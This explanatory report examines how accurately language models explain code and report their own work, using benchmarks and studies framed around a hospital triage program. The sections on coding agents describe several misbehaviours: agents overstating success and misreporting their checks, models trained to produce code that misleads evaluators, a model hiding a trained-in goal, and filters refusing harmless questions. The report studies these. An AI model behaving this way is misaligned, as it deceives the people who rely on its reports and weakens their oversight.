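Giving the model definitions of the flaws raised its detection of missing steps from 31% to 79% without adding false alarms. Telling it to look specifically for a missing premise raised detection to 90%, but the model then also objected to half of the sound chains. If one explanation in ten had a serious omission, a checker with those rates would correctly flag nine of every hundred explanations and wrongly flag 45. Park and colleagues point out that what a model catches depends partly on whether the person instructing it already suspects that kind of error.

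People found missing steps much harder to detect than the other flaws, and many still relied on the reasoning. In 27.5% of the cases with a missing step, the participant overlooked it and reported high trust in the system or strong agreement with the verdict. The figure was 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for invented details. Some participants may have considered the missing step too obvious to need stating. People may not always do worse on omissions. In another study cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions and errors at similar rates, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

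Gaps may be harder to spot in a description of a program than in an argument. When an argument lacks a necessary step, its conclusion no longer follows, and an attentive reader can notice that. The description of the triage program still makes sense without a sentence about blank fields, so a reader has no similar clue that something is missing.

Models can often overlook omissions even when they have the original to compare against. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a code change and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best model scored 40.0% on a measure that penalizes both overlooking missing lines and naming wrong ones. When the researchers instead inserted lines that were not in the original, all three models they tested scored at least 86.2%. Newer models have since replaced these, but Fox and colleagues found a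 similar pattern in 2026 with models that checked medical notes against transcripts. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, eight setups of the checking model scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling a correct note from one with an added or altered fact, but 0.50 to 0.63 when the flawed note left out a fact.

### Checking claims and checking code

As with the shorter description of 40 statements, checking a random sample of claims can expose a careless explainer but will probably miss a single mistake. If four of 200 claims are false, 30 checks will find at least one about 48% of the time, and 100 checks will do so about 94% of the time. If only one claim is false, 30 checks will find it 15% of the time. Thirty checks without a failure are good evidence that fewer than 18 of the 200 claims are false, which may not be enough assurance for a hospital.

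Checking a sample of the explanation's claims cannot reveal an omission, however large the sample. The director could have all 200 claims checked and never learn that the program replaces a blank reading with 120, because no claim mentions it. To find that out, somebody has to start from the program rather than the explanation.

Reviewers could check a description of a 12,000-line program by picking lines at random, working out what each one does, and seeing whether the description covers it. Suppose 120 of the lines, or 1%, do something important that the description omits. A random sample of 100 lines has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. If understanding each sampled line means reading 15 lines of code, then at ten lines a minute the smaller sample takes two and a half hours and the larger one takes seven and a half.

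This is a reasonable way to find out that a description skips a large part of the program. But the rule for blank readings might be a single line, and a sample of 100 lines would include it less than 1% of the time. Reading every line that uses the blood-pressure value would be better, but someone would first have to suspect a problem with blood pressure. With either method, the reader also has to recognize that the line matters.

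Fox and colleagues also got better results when they had a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the medical note, rather than asking it whether the note lacked anything. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. Another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. The best of the scored setups without such a list flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions, with 6.5% false alarms. Even with the list, the models missed most of the omissions. A similar procedure for code would list what each part of the program does and look for each item in the description.

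A reader of the code can also miss what the program lacks. If the triage program has no question about whether the caller is pregnant, no line contains the mistake, so reviewing a sample of lines can't reveal it. Someone has to check the program for each item on a list from another source, such as a clinical guideline.

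## How accurately do models describe code they are shown?

The director also needs to know how often an explainer's statements are false. This is hard to measure, partly because a model can summarize a program correctly without following its logic. A model trained on thousands of sorting programs can usually do this for a new one, because most sorting programs work in one of a few standard ways.

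### Changing the program to see whether the summary changes

In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Pu and colleagues, from the University of Waterloo and Carnegie Mellon University, get around this problem with *mutations*, small deliberate changes that alter a program's behaviour. If a summary reflects what the code does, it should change when the behaviour changes. Their test has four steps:

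1. A model explains a program in plain English.
2. The researchers change the program slightly, for instance by deleting a statement, altering a number or reversing a comparison.
3. The same model explains the changed program in a new session, with the same instructions.
4. A person compares the two explanations. The model passes if the person can tell from them what changed.

One of the programs stores numbers in a heap, a structure that keeps its smallest element first. A function called `get_min` returns that element with the line `return self.heap[0]`. The researchers changed the 0 to −1, which in Python selects the last element, usually not the smallest. GPT-4 still summarized the changed function as "This method returns the smallest element in the heap".

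Khatib and colleagues first made 324 changes to 12 programs that GPT-4 had helped to write. The table shows how often GPT-4 passed. (A class bundles data with the functions that work on it, and a multithreaded program runs several sequences of instructions at once.)

| Type of program | Changes that a person could identify from GPT-4's summaries |
|---|---|
| Single function | 76.5% |
| Single class | 33.3% |
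| Several classes | 28.4% |
| Several classes, multithreaded | 17.3% |

The median program length was 60 lines for changes that showed up in the summaries and 116 lines for those that didn't. Neither the kind of change nor its position in the program made a statistically significant difference overall. Each row of the table covers 81 changes but only three programs, so the overall decline is more reliable than the exact figures. Part of the decline may come from omissions rather than misreading, since a summary has less room for each line of a longer program.

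The researchers then made 150 changes to 50 programs that people had written to solve programming problems. GPT-4 passed on 49.3% of these changes, and GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, passed on 85.3%. In more than 48% of the cases GPT-5.2 passed, its answer also included an explicit warning that something was wrong, such as that the code would crash. In 12 of its 22 failures, the researchers had removed, repeated or moved statements. Together with the earlier tests, this made 624 evaluations on 62 programs.

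These human-written programs are mostly single functions, though. Khatib and colleagues did not run GPT-5.2 on the programs with several classes or threads, where GPT-4 did worst. They expect GPT-5.2 to do worse there than on single functions, but probably not as badly as GPT-4. The 85.3% result is therefore for a late-2025 model on short code, while the steep decline with complexity was measured in GPT-4.

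### Describing the usual algorithm instead of the code

Some of the summaries failed because they were too general. In a program that finds the links with the lowest total weight that connect a set of points, the researchers deleted the value from one `return` statement, so the function returned nothing at that point and the program broke. Neither the summary of the original code nor the summary of the altered code specified what the function returns there, so comparing them could not have revealed the change.

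Other summaries were false. The researchers removed a line from a merge sort that moves an index forward by one, and GPT-4 still described the index as moving forward, as it does in a normal merge sort. In another program, a table is supposed to grow when its number of items divided by its capacity exceeds 0.7. The researchers changed the division to a multiplication, and GPT-4 still described a division. A reader who knows the standard algorithms would find both statements believable.

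A summary could fail the test either by stating a falsehood or by leaving out the relevant detail, so with a pass rate of 17.3%, many of the other 82.7% of summaries may have contained no falsehood. The test is also harsh because it uses code that has been tampered with. The standard description of merge sort would have been correct for the unaltered code, so a model's error rate on ordinary code should be much lower than these figures suggest.

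But the director is worried about the places where the code departs from what people expect, and a model's explanation may be least reliable there. Suppose a misplaced minus sign makes the triage program lower the urgency level for high blood pressure. A model that has learned how triage normally works may report that the program raises it.

GPT-5.2's tendency to point out bugs is encouraging, but it may not extend to every kind of program. Khatib and colleagues suggest that the model may be recognizing departures from well-known algorithms rather than reasoning deeply about the code. Unlike merge sort, a hospital's own rule about which callers to ring back within the hour has no standard version, so the model may not recognize an error in it. But there is also no standard version for the model to describe by mistake in place of the actual code.

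### Why names mislead models

Text inside a program can also make a model's summary inaccurate. One function in the mutation study printed each customer's name and wallet balance. The researchers changed it to print the contents of the customer's shopping cart but kept the label "Wallet:". GPT-4 said that the changed function printed wallet balances.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models*, studied this effect by renaming functions and variables. Programmers choose these names for human readers, and replacing one consistently normally doesn't change how the program behaves. The researchers used either placeholders such as `func0` and `var1` or names taken from an unrelated function. They then showed models the code with two descriptions, one of what it did and one of the function that had supplied the misleading names, and asked which was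 right, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

When placeholders replaced the names, three of the four models still chose the right description almost every time, so the rest of the code gave them enough information. But when the names were misleading, the same three models chose wrongly in more than a fifth of cases.

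In another task, GPT-3.5 had to finish a function that computes the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of some numbers from their mean. It succeeded with the original names and with placeholders. When the researchers renamed the function `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code that counted even and odd numbers, although the existing lines computed an average. This is one example, but changing a function's name also harmed summaries more on average than changing the name of an input or a variable.

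A likely reason is that names are usually accurate in the code that models learn from. A function called `get_min` normally returns the minimum, so a model that relies on names will usually predict correctly. Shen and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis because they observed only what the models wrote, not how the models produced it.

They also roughly tested how much a summary depends on the structure of the code. They shuffled all the words and symbols of each program into random order, which destroys its logic, and asked GPT-3.5 for a one-sentence summary. On a measure of how closely the wording matches a human description, these summaries scored 15.04, compared with 14.97 for otherwise intact code with placeholder names and 18.75 for the original code. Apparently a program's vocabulary is enough to produce a passable sentence about its topic. The result is also a reason to distrust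 studies that grade summaries by their wording.

Shen and colleagues either warned models that names in the code might be wrong and had them substitute placeholders before answering, or gave them worked examples with altered names. Some scores improved, but none of these methods closed the gap in scores between code with original names and code with misleading ones.

Names mattered much less when nearby code made the answer clear. The researchers asked models for a variable's type, such as a number or a list, in 317 cases where the surrounding lines determined it. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by at most about three percentage points, and sometimes improved it.

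All of these models are old. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini are several generations behind current systems, so their error rates aren't good estimates for a 2026 model. There is some evidence that newer models share the tendency. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed readable code from a deliberately scrambled version that contained wrong but plausible names, and it kept such names in its reconstruction. This is weaker evidence than a false summary would be, because a model could understand what a function does and still keep its wrong name.

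The model that writes a synthesized program also chooses its names, which reflect what each function is supposed to do. If a function called `raise_urgency` lowers the urgency level for some callers, an explainer that relies on the name will describe the intended behaviour instead of the actual behaviour. The hospital could ask for a second description of the program with placeholder names and look for disagreements, but placeholders also remove useful information, and Shen and colleagues do not recommend them as a general safeguard.

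### Questions about whole repositories

Newer benchmarks test models on a *repository*, meaning all the files in a software project. The model usually works as an agent, so it can search and open the files, and often run the software, before it answers. This is closer to the director's situation than asking a model once to summarize a short function.

Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) includes 124 questions that professional engineers wrote about 11 open-source projects. One is about the sequence of connection attempts a mail server makes when the receiving server never responds. For each question, the engineers listed the facts that a correct answer must contain, more than ten on average, and an answer passes only if it contains all of them. A language model grades the answers. Its judgements agreed with people's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect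 agreement.

Claude Opus 5 passed the most questions, at 63.2%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 60.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 59.1%. The margin of error is about five points, so the three are practically level. Some of the failures may be refusals rather than mistakes. Scale Labs attaches a warning to several Claude Fable and GPT results, including those for Fable 5.1 and Astra, because security filters blocked harmless questions. Gemini 3 Flash scored lowest, at 8.2%.

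Models have improved quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 passed on 33.3% of the questions, version 4.7 on 40.3%, version 4.8 on 57.3% and Opus 5 on 63.2%. Any error rate for explainers goes out of date within months, and the newer rate is usually lower, which helps the director.

A pass rate of 63% sounds worse than it is, because one missing fact fails the whole answer. If each answer needs 12 facts and each failed answer lacks only one, then the model supplied

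$$1-\frac{0.37}{12} \approx 97\%$$

of all the required facts. If failed answers lack most of their facts, the share is much lower. Hu (2026), in *RepoEviAgent*, gives a case near the favourable end. A small model that Hu trained for this work passed on 53.3% of 60 SWE Atlas questions, with an average score of 0.928 out of 1.

When the best models failed, they had often left something out. Raghavendra and colleagues describe a question about an email service that sometimes forwarded replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 started the software, created two contacts with the same reply address, sent test messages and showed how a reply reached the wrong person. It still failed because it never tried a message that matched no contact. Claude models' most common failure, at 46%, was to explain the code when the question called for evidence from running it.

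The answers also vary from one attempt to the next. Across the full SWE Atlas suite, which also covers writing tests and reorganizing code, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 43.5% of attempts, but it succeeded on all three attempts for only 29.2% of tasks. A director who gets a good answer once can't assume that the model would give it again.

### Which questions are hard?

Hu also built a benchmark of 334 questions about 168 repositories and reported results by type of question. An answer again had to contain every required fact. The table gives the average for five models, and the result for GLM-5.3, which did best. (GLM-5.3 also helped to select the material for the benchmark, which may have favoured it.)

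| Type of question | Average of five models | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Using interfaces and libraries | 63.0% | 80.0% |
| Getting to know the code | 58.2% | 75.4% |
| Finding the cause of a problem | 57.3% | 81.8% |
| Security | 55.2% | 79.0% |
| Architecture and design | 49.0% | 73.1% |
| Data and how it changes | 41.7% | 75.0% |
| Error handling | 32.3% | 61.5% |
| Things that happen at the same time | 15.0% | 62.5% |

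The last two rows rest on only 13 and 8 questions, so their exact values mean little. But *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (2026) also found that models had trouble with unusual cases. The two older models it tested on Python functions did best on questions about a function's purpose and worst on questions about edge cases. How the triage program treats a blank blood-pressure field is a matter of error handling, so an explainer may get it wrong even if it correctly describes the program's purpose and overall design.

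Sorting questions by their first word is less useful. *Why* questions were the easiest and *how* questions the hardest in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026), but both scored higher than *what* and *where* questions in *DeepRepoQA* (2026). In *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), all four kinds scored between 0.84 and 0.87 out of 1.

Those last scores are among the most favourable. Zhang and colleagues removed all comments and documentation from ten well-known Python projects, then had four models answer 528 questions about them. The models averaged 0.857, compared with 0.500 when they could not see the code. Restoring the documentation added less than 0.01. The models had evidently learned a good deal about these projects in training, which wouldn't help with a new triage program. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored lowest without the code,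 scored as high as any other model with it.

Lenient grading accounts for some of the difference from SWE Atlas. A third of each score was for naming specific files and functions, which models with access to the code almost always did. A model also wrote the reference answers, and no person checked them. The researchers left all the names in the code unchanged and acknowledge that descriptive names probably contributed to the high scores.

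*RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's score can depend on the grading method. Its 500 questions come from real developer discussions about repositories that average about 380,000 lines. In one comparison, the same grader gave GPT-5.2 91.3% when it rated answers overall, but 76.3% when it had to work through a checklist of facts.

On the full set of questions, with the checklist, GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score of 20 models, at 62.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 gave perfect answers more often than any other model, but only 27.5% of the time. Perfect answers were rarest on questions about what the software does and how data moves through it, the kind a medical director would ask.

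Yang and colleagues also found that models scored higher for clarity than for accuracy. GPT-5.4 earned 85.6% of the points for clarity and organization but 57.6% for facts. It also scored slightly below the older GPT-5.2 overall, so a newer model isn't always better at explaining code. A reader who judges explanations by how well organized they are will trust too many wrong ones. Length isn't a reliable guide either. In Hu's benchmark, average answer length ranged from 1,260 to 2,553 words, with no consistent relation to accuracy, although Scale Labs found that longer answers tended to do better.

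### From short functions to long programs

For short pieces of code, there is fairly consistent evidence that models become less accurate as size and complexity increase. In *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 correctly predicted the output of 93.5% of simple functions and 52.8% of complex ones. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) asked models whether a program had a stated property. An ordinary model caught 80.8% of violations in programs of up to 25 lines, but 30.4% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Extra training on records of how bugs unfold, combined with step-by-step reasoning, raised these figures to 91.7% and 57.1%, but accuracy still fell with length.

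The models' accuracy on programs that did have the property stayed fairly stable as length increased. This makes a model's answer that a program has the property less reliable for longer programs. If one program in five violates the property, and the model correctly clears 90% of the others at any length, then based on the ordinary model's figures, about 5% of the short programs it clears would contain a violation, compared with 16% of the longer ones.

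Current models answer a good share of hard questions about repositories thirty times as long as a 12,000-line program, so extending this decline to 12,000 lines would underestimate them. A question about one rule may depend on only a few hundred lines, and an agent that finds them can ignore the rest. How widely the relevant code is spread seems to matter more than the program's length. *SWE-QA* (2026) tested 15 models on questions that require combining several pieces of code, and found persistent weaknesses where those pieces were scattered and depended on one another. The urgency level in the triage program may be such a case if forty different places can change it.

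There is much less evidence on how total size affects the newest models. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Raghavendra and colleagues broke their results down by size. *Deep Agentic Search* compared two search methods across 15 projects of up to 861,000 lines and found that the gap between them narrowed in larger projects, but that doesn't settle whether the answers got worse. The mutation study, which is the most direct test of whether a description follows the code, has not been run with a recent model on anything longer than short programs.

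The hospital could run a version of that study on its own program. A programmer would make 50 changes, one at a time, each altering the correct answer to one of the director's questions. For example, they might move the blood-pressure threshold from 180 to 200, then ask the explainer in a new session whether a reading of 190 raises the urgency level. If the explainer got 45 of the 50 right, its true success rate on changes of this kind would probably be between 78% and 97%. Unlike any public benchmark result, this one would apply to the hospital's own program and explainer, but it would cover only the kinds of fault the programmer thought to introduce.

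## Can a model be relied on to describe its own code and work?

The model that wrote the triage program may seem the obvious one to explain it. How far to believe its answers depends on what the medical director asks. Take the rule that raises the urgency level when systolic blood pressure exceeds 180. The director might ask:

- What does the rule do if the nurse leaves the blood-pressure field blank?
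- Why did you set the threshold at 180 rather than 160?
- What did you do to check that the rule works?

A programmer can settle the question about blank fields by reading or running the code. The question about checking can be compared against a log of the commands the model ran and their results, if there is one. But there may be no way to confirm the answer about the threshold. If some pattern in the training data led the model to write 180, the reason isn't in the code or the log.

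A model that wrote a program has little advantage in explaining what the code does over another model with the same files. It may also have the original request and its own earlier messages, which can help it find the relevant lines but can also lead it to describe the intended program instead of the actual one. The error rates researchers have measured on code from other sources are therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating how often a model misdescribes its own code.

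### Why did the model write it that way?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, gives a reason to doubt a model's explanations of its own output. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and generates one word after another to suit the new request. A true explanation would have to draw on facts about the earlier run, such as the activations or training data involved, and the model can't report those facts if it has no access to them while it writes. Asking for the output and the explanation in a single request may improve the output, but it doesn't give the model a view of its own workings. Sarkar calls the resulting texts *exoplanations* because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

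Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. That is a correct way to add, but it isn't how the network got the answer.

Sarkar's argument is a much weaker objection to explanations of what code does. The model has the code in its input when it writes the explanation, so it doesn't need access to the run that produced the code. Sarkar makes a similar distinction for spreadsheets, where an explanation of the generated formula matters far more to users than an explanation of how the model came to generate it.

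*Intelligent Coding Systems Should Write Programs with Justifications* (2025), a position paper, argues that coding systems should give justifications that accurately reflect their internal process and that software can verify against the code. Meeting one requirement doesn't guarantee meeting the other. If the model writes "I used 180 because the national guideline does", checking the code can confirm that it uses 180, but not that the guideline was the model's reason for choosing it.

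Often the director won't need to know whether the model chose 180 because of the guideline. A doctor can look up the guideline, and if it does use 180, the threshold is justified either way. The model's actual reasons matter more if the hospital suspects a backdoor, but asking the model is then least likely to help. Anthropic reports that a version of Claude trained to pursue a hidden goal was reluctant to reveal it when researchers asked directly.

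Newer experiments have tested Sarkar's premise that models lack access to their own processing. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that, after extra training for the task, a model explained its own internal computations more accurately than other, even more capable, models did. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted the representation of a concept into a model's activations to see whether its self-reports would change. They concluded that current models have at least a limited form of introspective awareness.

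Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, thought this conclusion premature, because a model might only be detecting that something is unusual. They added trials that pushed a model towards a concept through the prompt alone, without changing its activations. The four models they tested, which did not include Claude, often reported tampering anyway. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), concludes that models can have privileged access to their own workings on some tasks under favourable conditions, but not universally or reliably. The "cannot" in Sarkar's title is therefore too strong, but detecting an inserted concept is very different from reporting why one threshold seemed better than another.

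The hospital could also save the reasoning that many models write before they produce code. It at least comes before the code, rather than in response to a later question about it. It can still mislead. Anthropic found that Claude, when given a hint about the answer to a hard calculation, sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

### What did the model do to check its work?

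Coding agents usually finish with a report of what they did. This report should be easier to get right than an account of the model's reasons, because the agent can read the log of its commands and their results.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study from Peking University and Microsoft, examined agents' reports of their own work in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and agents. The study calls a claim in a report *unfaithful* if it is false or if the agent's records don't support it. A correct guess therefore also counts as unfaithful.

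In one conversation, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only after the user complained, and found that it discarded every statement it should have run, because each chunk of database code began with a comment. The agent had added the calls, so a list of its edits would have supported its report. But it was wrong about what the code did, even though it had just worked on that code.

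To find cases like this, Yang and colleagues started from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which had used a language model to pick out conversations in which developers objected to something an agent had done. They kept the objections about inaccurate reports where the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They compared each disputed claim with the records and could classify 339 of them.

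| Problem with the claim | Share of 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent raised a default search limit from 100 to 20,000, but the page still asked for 100 results |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for silence without ruling out the others |
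| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | An agent reported a fix "deployed and healthy" after a health check on an older version |

(Some claims had more than one problem, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

When agents wrongly claimed success, it was often because they had checked less than they reported. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the software it would connect to, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the next attempt. For the triage program, an agent might similarly report that the blood-pressure rule works after testing it on a single caller.

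The faulty technical explanations are the errors most relevant to the director, who wants a model to explain code. In 25 of these 42 claims, the agent stated a cause as fact when its observations had not established it, and in the other 17 it gave a wrong rule for how a tool or program behaves. Such errors may be more common than their 12.4% share suggests, because the collection contains only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. A user who tries a broken feature will notice the failure, but a wrong explanation of a working feature may never cause trouble.

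These cases all contain a disputed claim, so they can't show how often reports are wrong. To estimate that, Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 other sessions and took one report from each where they could. One author checked the claims in 435 reports against the records, and another verified the results. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

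Yang and colleagues say the figure describes only those 435 reports, not all of SWE-chat. They chose one report per session, so a report from a long session was less likely to be chosen than one from a short session. The developers had also chosen to share their logs from public projects, so the figure may not apply to private software such as a hospital's. It may also be too low, because they didn't count claims as unfaithful if these could not be confirmed or refuted from the records.

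An unfaithful claim isn't necessarily dishonest. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, counts a false report of completion as deception only if the agent had evidence of the problem, such as a failed test or a required check it never ran, and concealed or contradicted it in the report. A hidden test that later fails is not enough by itself. This distinction matters to anyone trying to correct the model, but the hospital gets the same false assurance either way.

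A smaller experiment in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) had a more encouraging result. Parikh ran 14 agent setups 18 times each on small coding tasks and compared their final messages with their command logs. He checked whether agents claimed that tests passed without running any, failed to mention a destructive command, or edited files and then wrote almost nothing. Most setups never did any of these. Gemini CLI did at least one of them in five runs, and Claude Code in two.

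Parikh's comparison catches only flagrant mismatches, though. The agent in the database example would have passed, because it had made the edits it reported. A setup with no flagrant mismatches in 18 runs could also still produce them in up to about 15% of runs.

Tang and colleagues found that agents' overall rate of problems per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of those problems. Agents may therefore be improving faster at writing code than at reporting on it.

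### Comparing reports with the records

Because the records exist, software can look for unfaithful claims before anyone relies on them. Yang and colleagues built a tool for this, FaithDetector, from the language model GPT-6 Astra. It takes a report, along with the conversation and tool records that precede it. It then picks out checkable claims, compares each with the records, and returns a verdict with the evidence and a reason. The kinds of error found in the disputed claims guide this process. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

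| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims it flagged | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Share of its flags that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines the two measures in the first two rows into one score. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for unfaithful claims (88.91% for FaithDetector) with the F1 for faithful ones (97.21%). The test covered 2,356 claims, and the published rates imply that about 480 were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed about 63 of these and wrongly flagged about 42 faithful claims.

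FaithDetector caught one report in which an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. It also raised false alarms, including one about a file that a standard installation command normally creates. It flagged the file because nobody had confirmed afterwards that it existed.

The people who designed the detector also labelled the test claims, so the detector and the labels may share mistakes. All the reports came from SWE-chat. As with descriptions of code, a programmer can check a reported fault, but a director who accepts a report because FaithDetector flagged nothing is relying on another opaque model. The hospital could get some of the same benefit by asking for reports that pair each claim with its evidence and list what remains untested. Yang and colleagues suggest that the plugin's report should have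 given the result of the test with the stand-in and said that startup in the real software "remains to be checked".

### Training that rewards convincing answers

One possible cause of overstated reports is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Raters can reward only what looks right to them. Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's explanations is true, and that raters approve a share $a$ of the true ones and $b$ of the false ones. The overall approval rate is

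$$pa+(1-p)b.$$

If half of the explanations are accurate ($p=0.5$), and raters approve 90% of the accurate ones ($a=0.9$) and 30% of the false ones ($b=0.3$), they approve 60% overall. If the model becomes more accurate and $p$ rises to 0.6, approval rises to 66%. If accuracy stays the same but the false explanations become more convincing, so that $b$ rises to 0.5, approval rises to 70%. Training on approval alone would favour the second change.

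In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in programs. They had too few human ratings of code to train on, but had noticed that people mostly judged programs by running two or three simple tests. They therefore rewarded a small coding model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Ten students then had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct.

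After the training, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, though correctness barely improved. They accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The wrong programs had also become harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching, so the students relied more on tests, and some wrong programs passed every test they wrote. A program written by a model with such training may be harder to inspect, which makes readers depend more on explanations.

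In another part of the study, models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers. Raters accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after one version of it. This task is closer to explaining code, but it is where the study is weakest. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model that supplied the rewards was not given the stories. They reran only one version of the training, with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, and it raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

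Chandna and colleagues found that the software used in the programming experiment had cut off roughly a third of the problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not repeat that experiment or the tests with people. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but it remains uncertain how strongly models respond to this incentive in ordinary training.

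Tang and colleagues suggest that rewards for current coding agents may favour working code and announcements of completion, because honest reporting is harder to measure. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly. Replacing human raters with models wouldn't necessarily help. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five models as judges of whether agents had completed their tasks. On one benchmark, no setup scored above 0.65 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, and the judges relied on confident closing language. Rewards from such judges would encourage agents to sound confident.

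Explanations can also go wrong when training does not reward them for being true. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) describes models that were trained to link explanations of code with the results of an automatic checker, but were not rewarded for writing explanations that matched the code. One model correctly labelled a program as taking time proportional to the square of its input's length, then described it in fluent English as adding up a list in a single pass. In the examples the researchers reviewed, the written explanations gave the right running time only about 18% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three options.

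Yang and colleagues propose scoring an agent's report separately from its work. They warn that penalizing only false claims would encourage omissions, and that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to make false claims that the detector misses.

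## Do readers who use explanations understand the program better?

An explanation may help the medical director *understand* the triage program well enough to predict, say, what it will do with a caller whose blood pressure is 185. It may help the director *catch a fault*, such as a line that lowers the urgency level where it should raise it. Or it may only make the director *feel* that the program makes sense. These outcomes don't always go together. A reader can understand what a program is for and still miss the line that defeats its purpose, or feel well informed without understanding the program or catching the fault.

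### Programs without their source code

A director who cannot read 12,000 lines is somewhat like a *reverse engineer*, who has to work out what a program does without its source code. Reverse engineers use a decompiler, a tool that turns the compiled program back into something like source code, but the result is hard to read because compiling discards comments and most names. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, observed 24 novices and 24 experts doing this work for a total of 109 hours.

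Each participant analysed two programs, a 427-line imitation of a server that takes commands over a network and a 461-line encrypted file manager. They could not run the programs, and had to explain in writing how someone could get each one to reveal a protected file. For one of the two, chosen at random, they could ask a language model to summarize a function, identify a known algorithm, suggest names or look for security flaws, and could also chat with it freely. Participants used the model 1,517 times in total.

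Two researchers scored each write-up from 0 to 8 for how much of the program it described correctly, and dividing the score by the minutes spent gave a rate of understanding. With the model, the novices' rate rose from about 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, which Basque and colleagues calculate as a gain of about 98%. There was then no significant difference between novices and experts. The experts' own rate barely changed when they had the model. (The paper elsewhere gives 0.06 as the novices' rate without a model, which would make their gain much smaller. But 0.04 fits better with their average score of 3.12 and working times of around 70 minutes.)

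This is good evidence that explanations can help inexperienced readers, but the measure is limited because it is a rate. Somebody who learns half as much in half the time scores the same, whereas a hospital would rather have the director learn more, even slowly. Participants also got some points for naming the algorithms in the program, which they could do by copying names from the model's answer.

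### Standard algorithms and custom code

The model was most useful for standard algorithms. Participants who had access to the model worked through such functions up to 2.4 times faster. The model correctly named the 13 functions that implemented known algorithms 85% of the time, and people did so 66% of the time. On 37 other functions, the model was right 57% of the time and people 65%, which is not a significant difference.

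On two functions with custom logic, experts with the model took more than three times as long as experts without it. The model may have confused them, or they may have saved time on routine code and spent it studying the unusual parts. Basque and colleagues favour the second explanation for experts in general.

Correct labels can help even when the reader has the source code. In *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025), Neumüller, Raschke and Tichy gave some of their 56 participants code labelled with the names of its algorithms and some information about them. The labels raised the median comprehension score by about 23% without changing how long people took.

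Such labels would help the director less, because most of a triage program's rules are the hospital's own and have no standard name.

### Invented flaws and repeated questions

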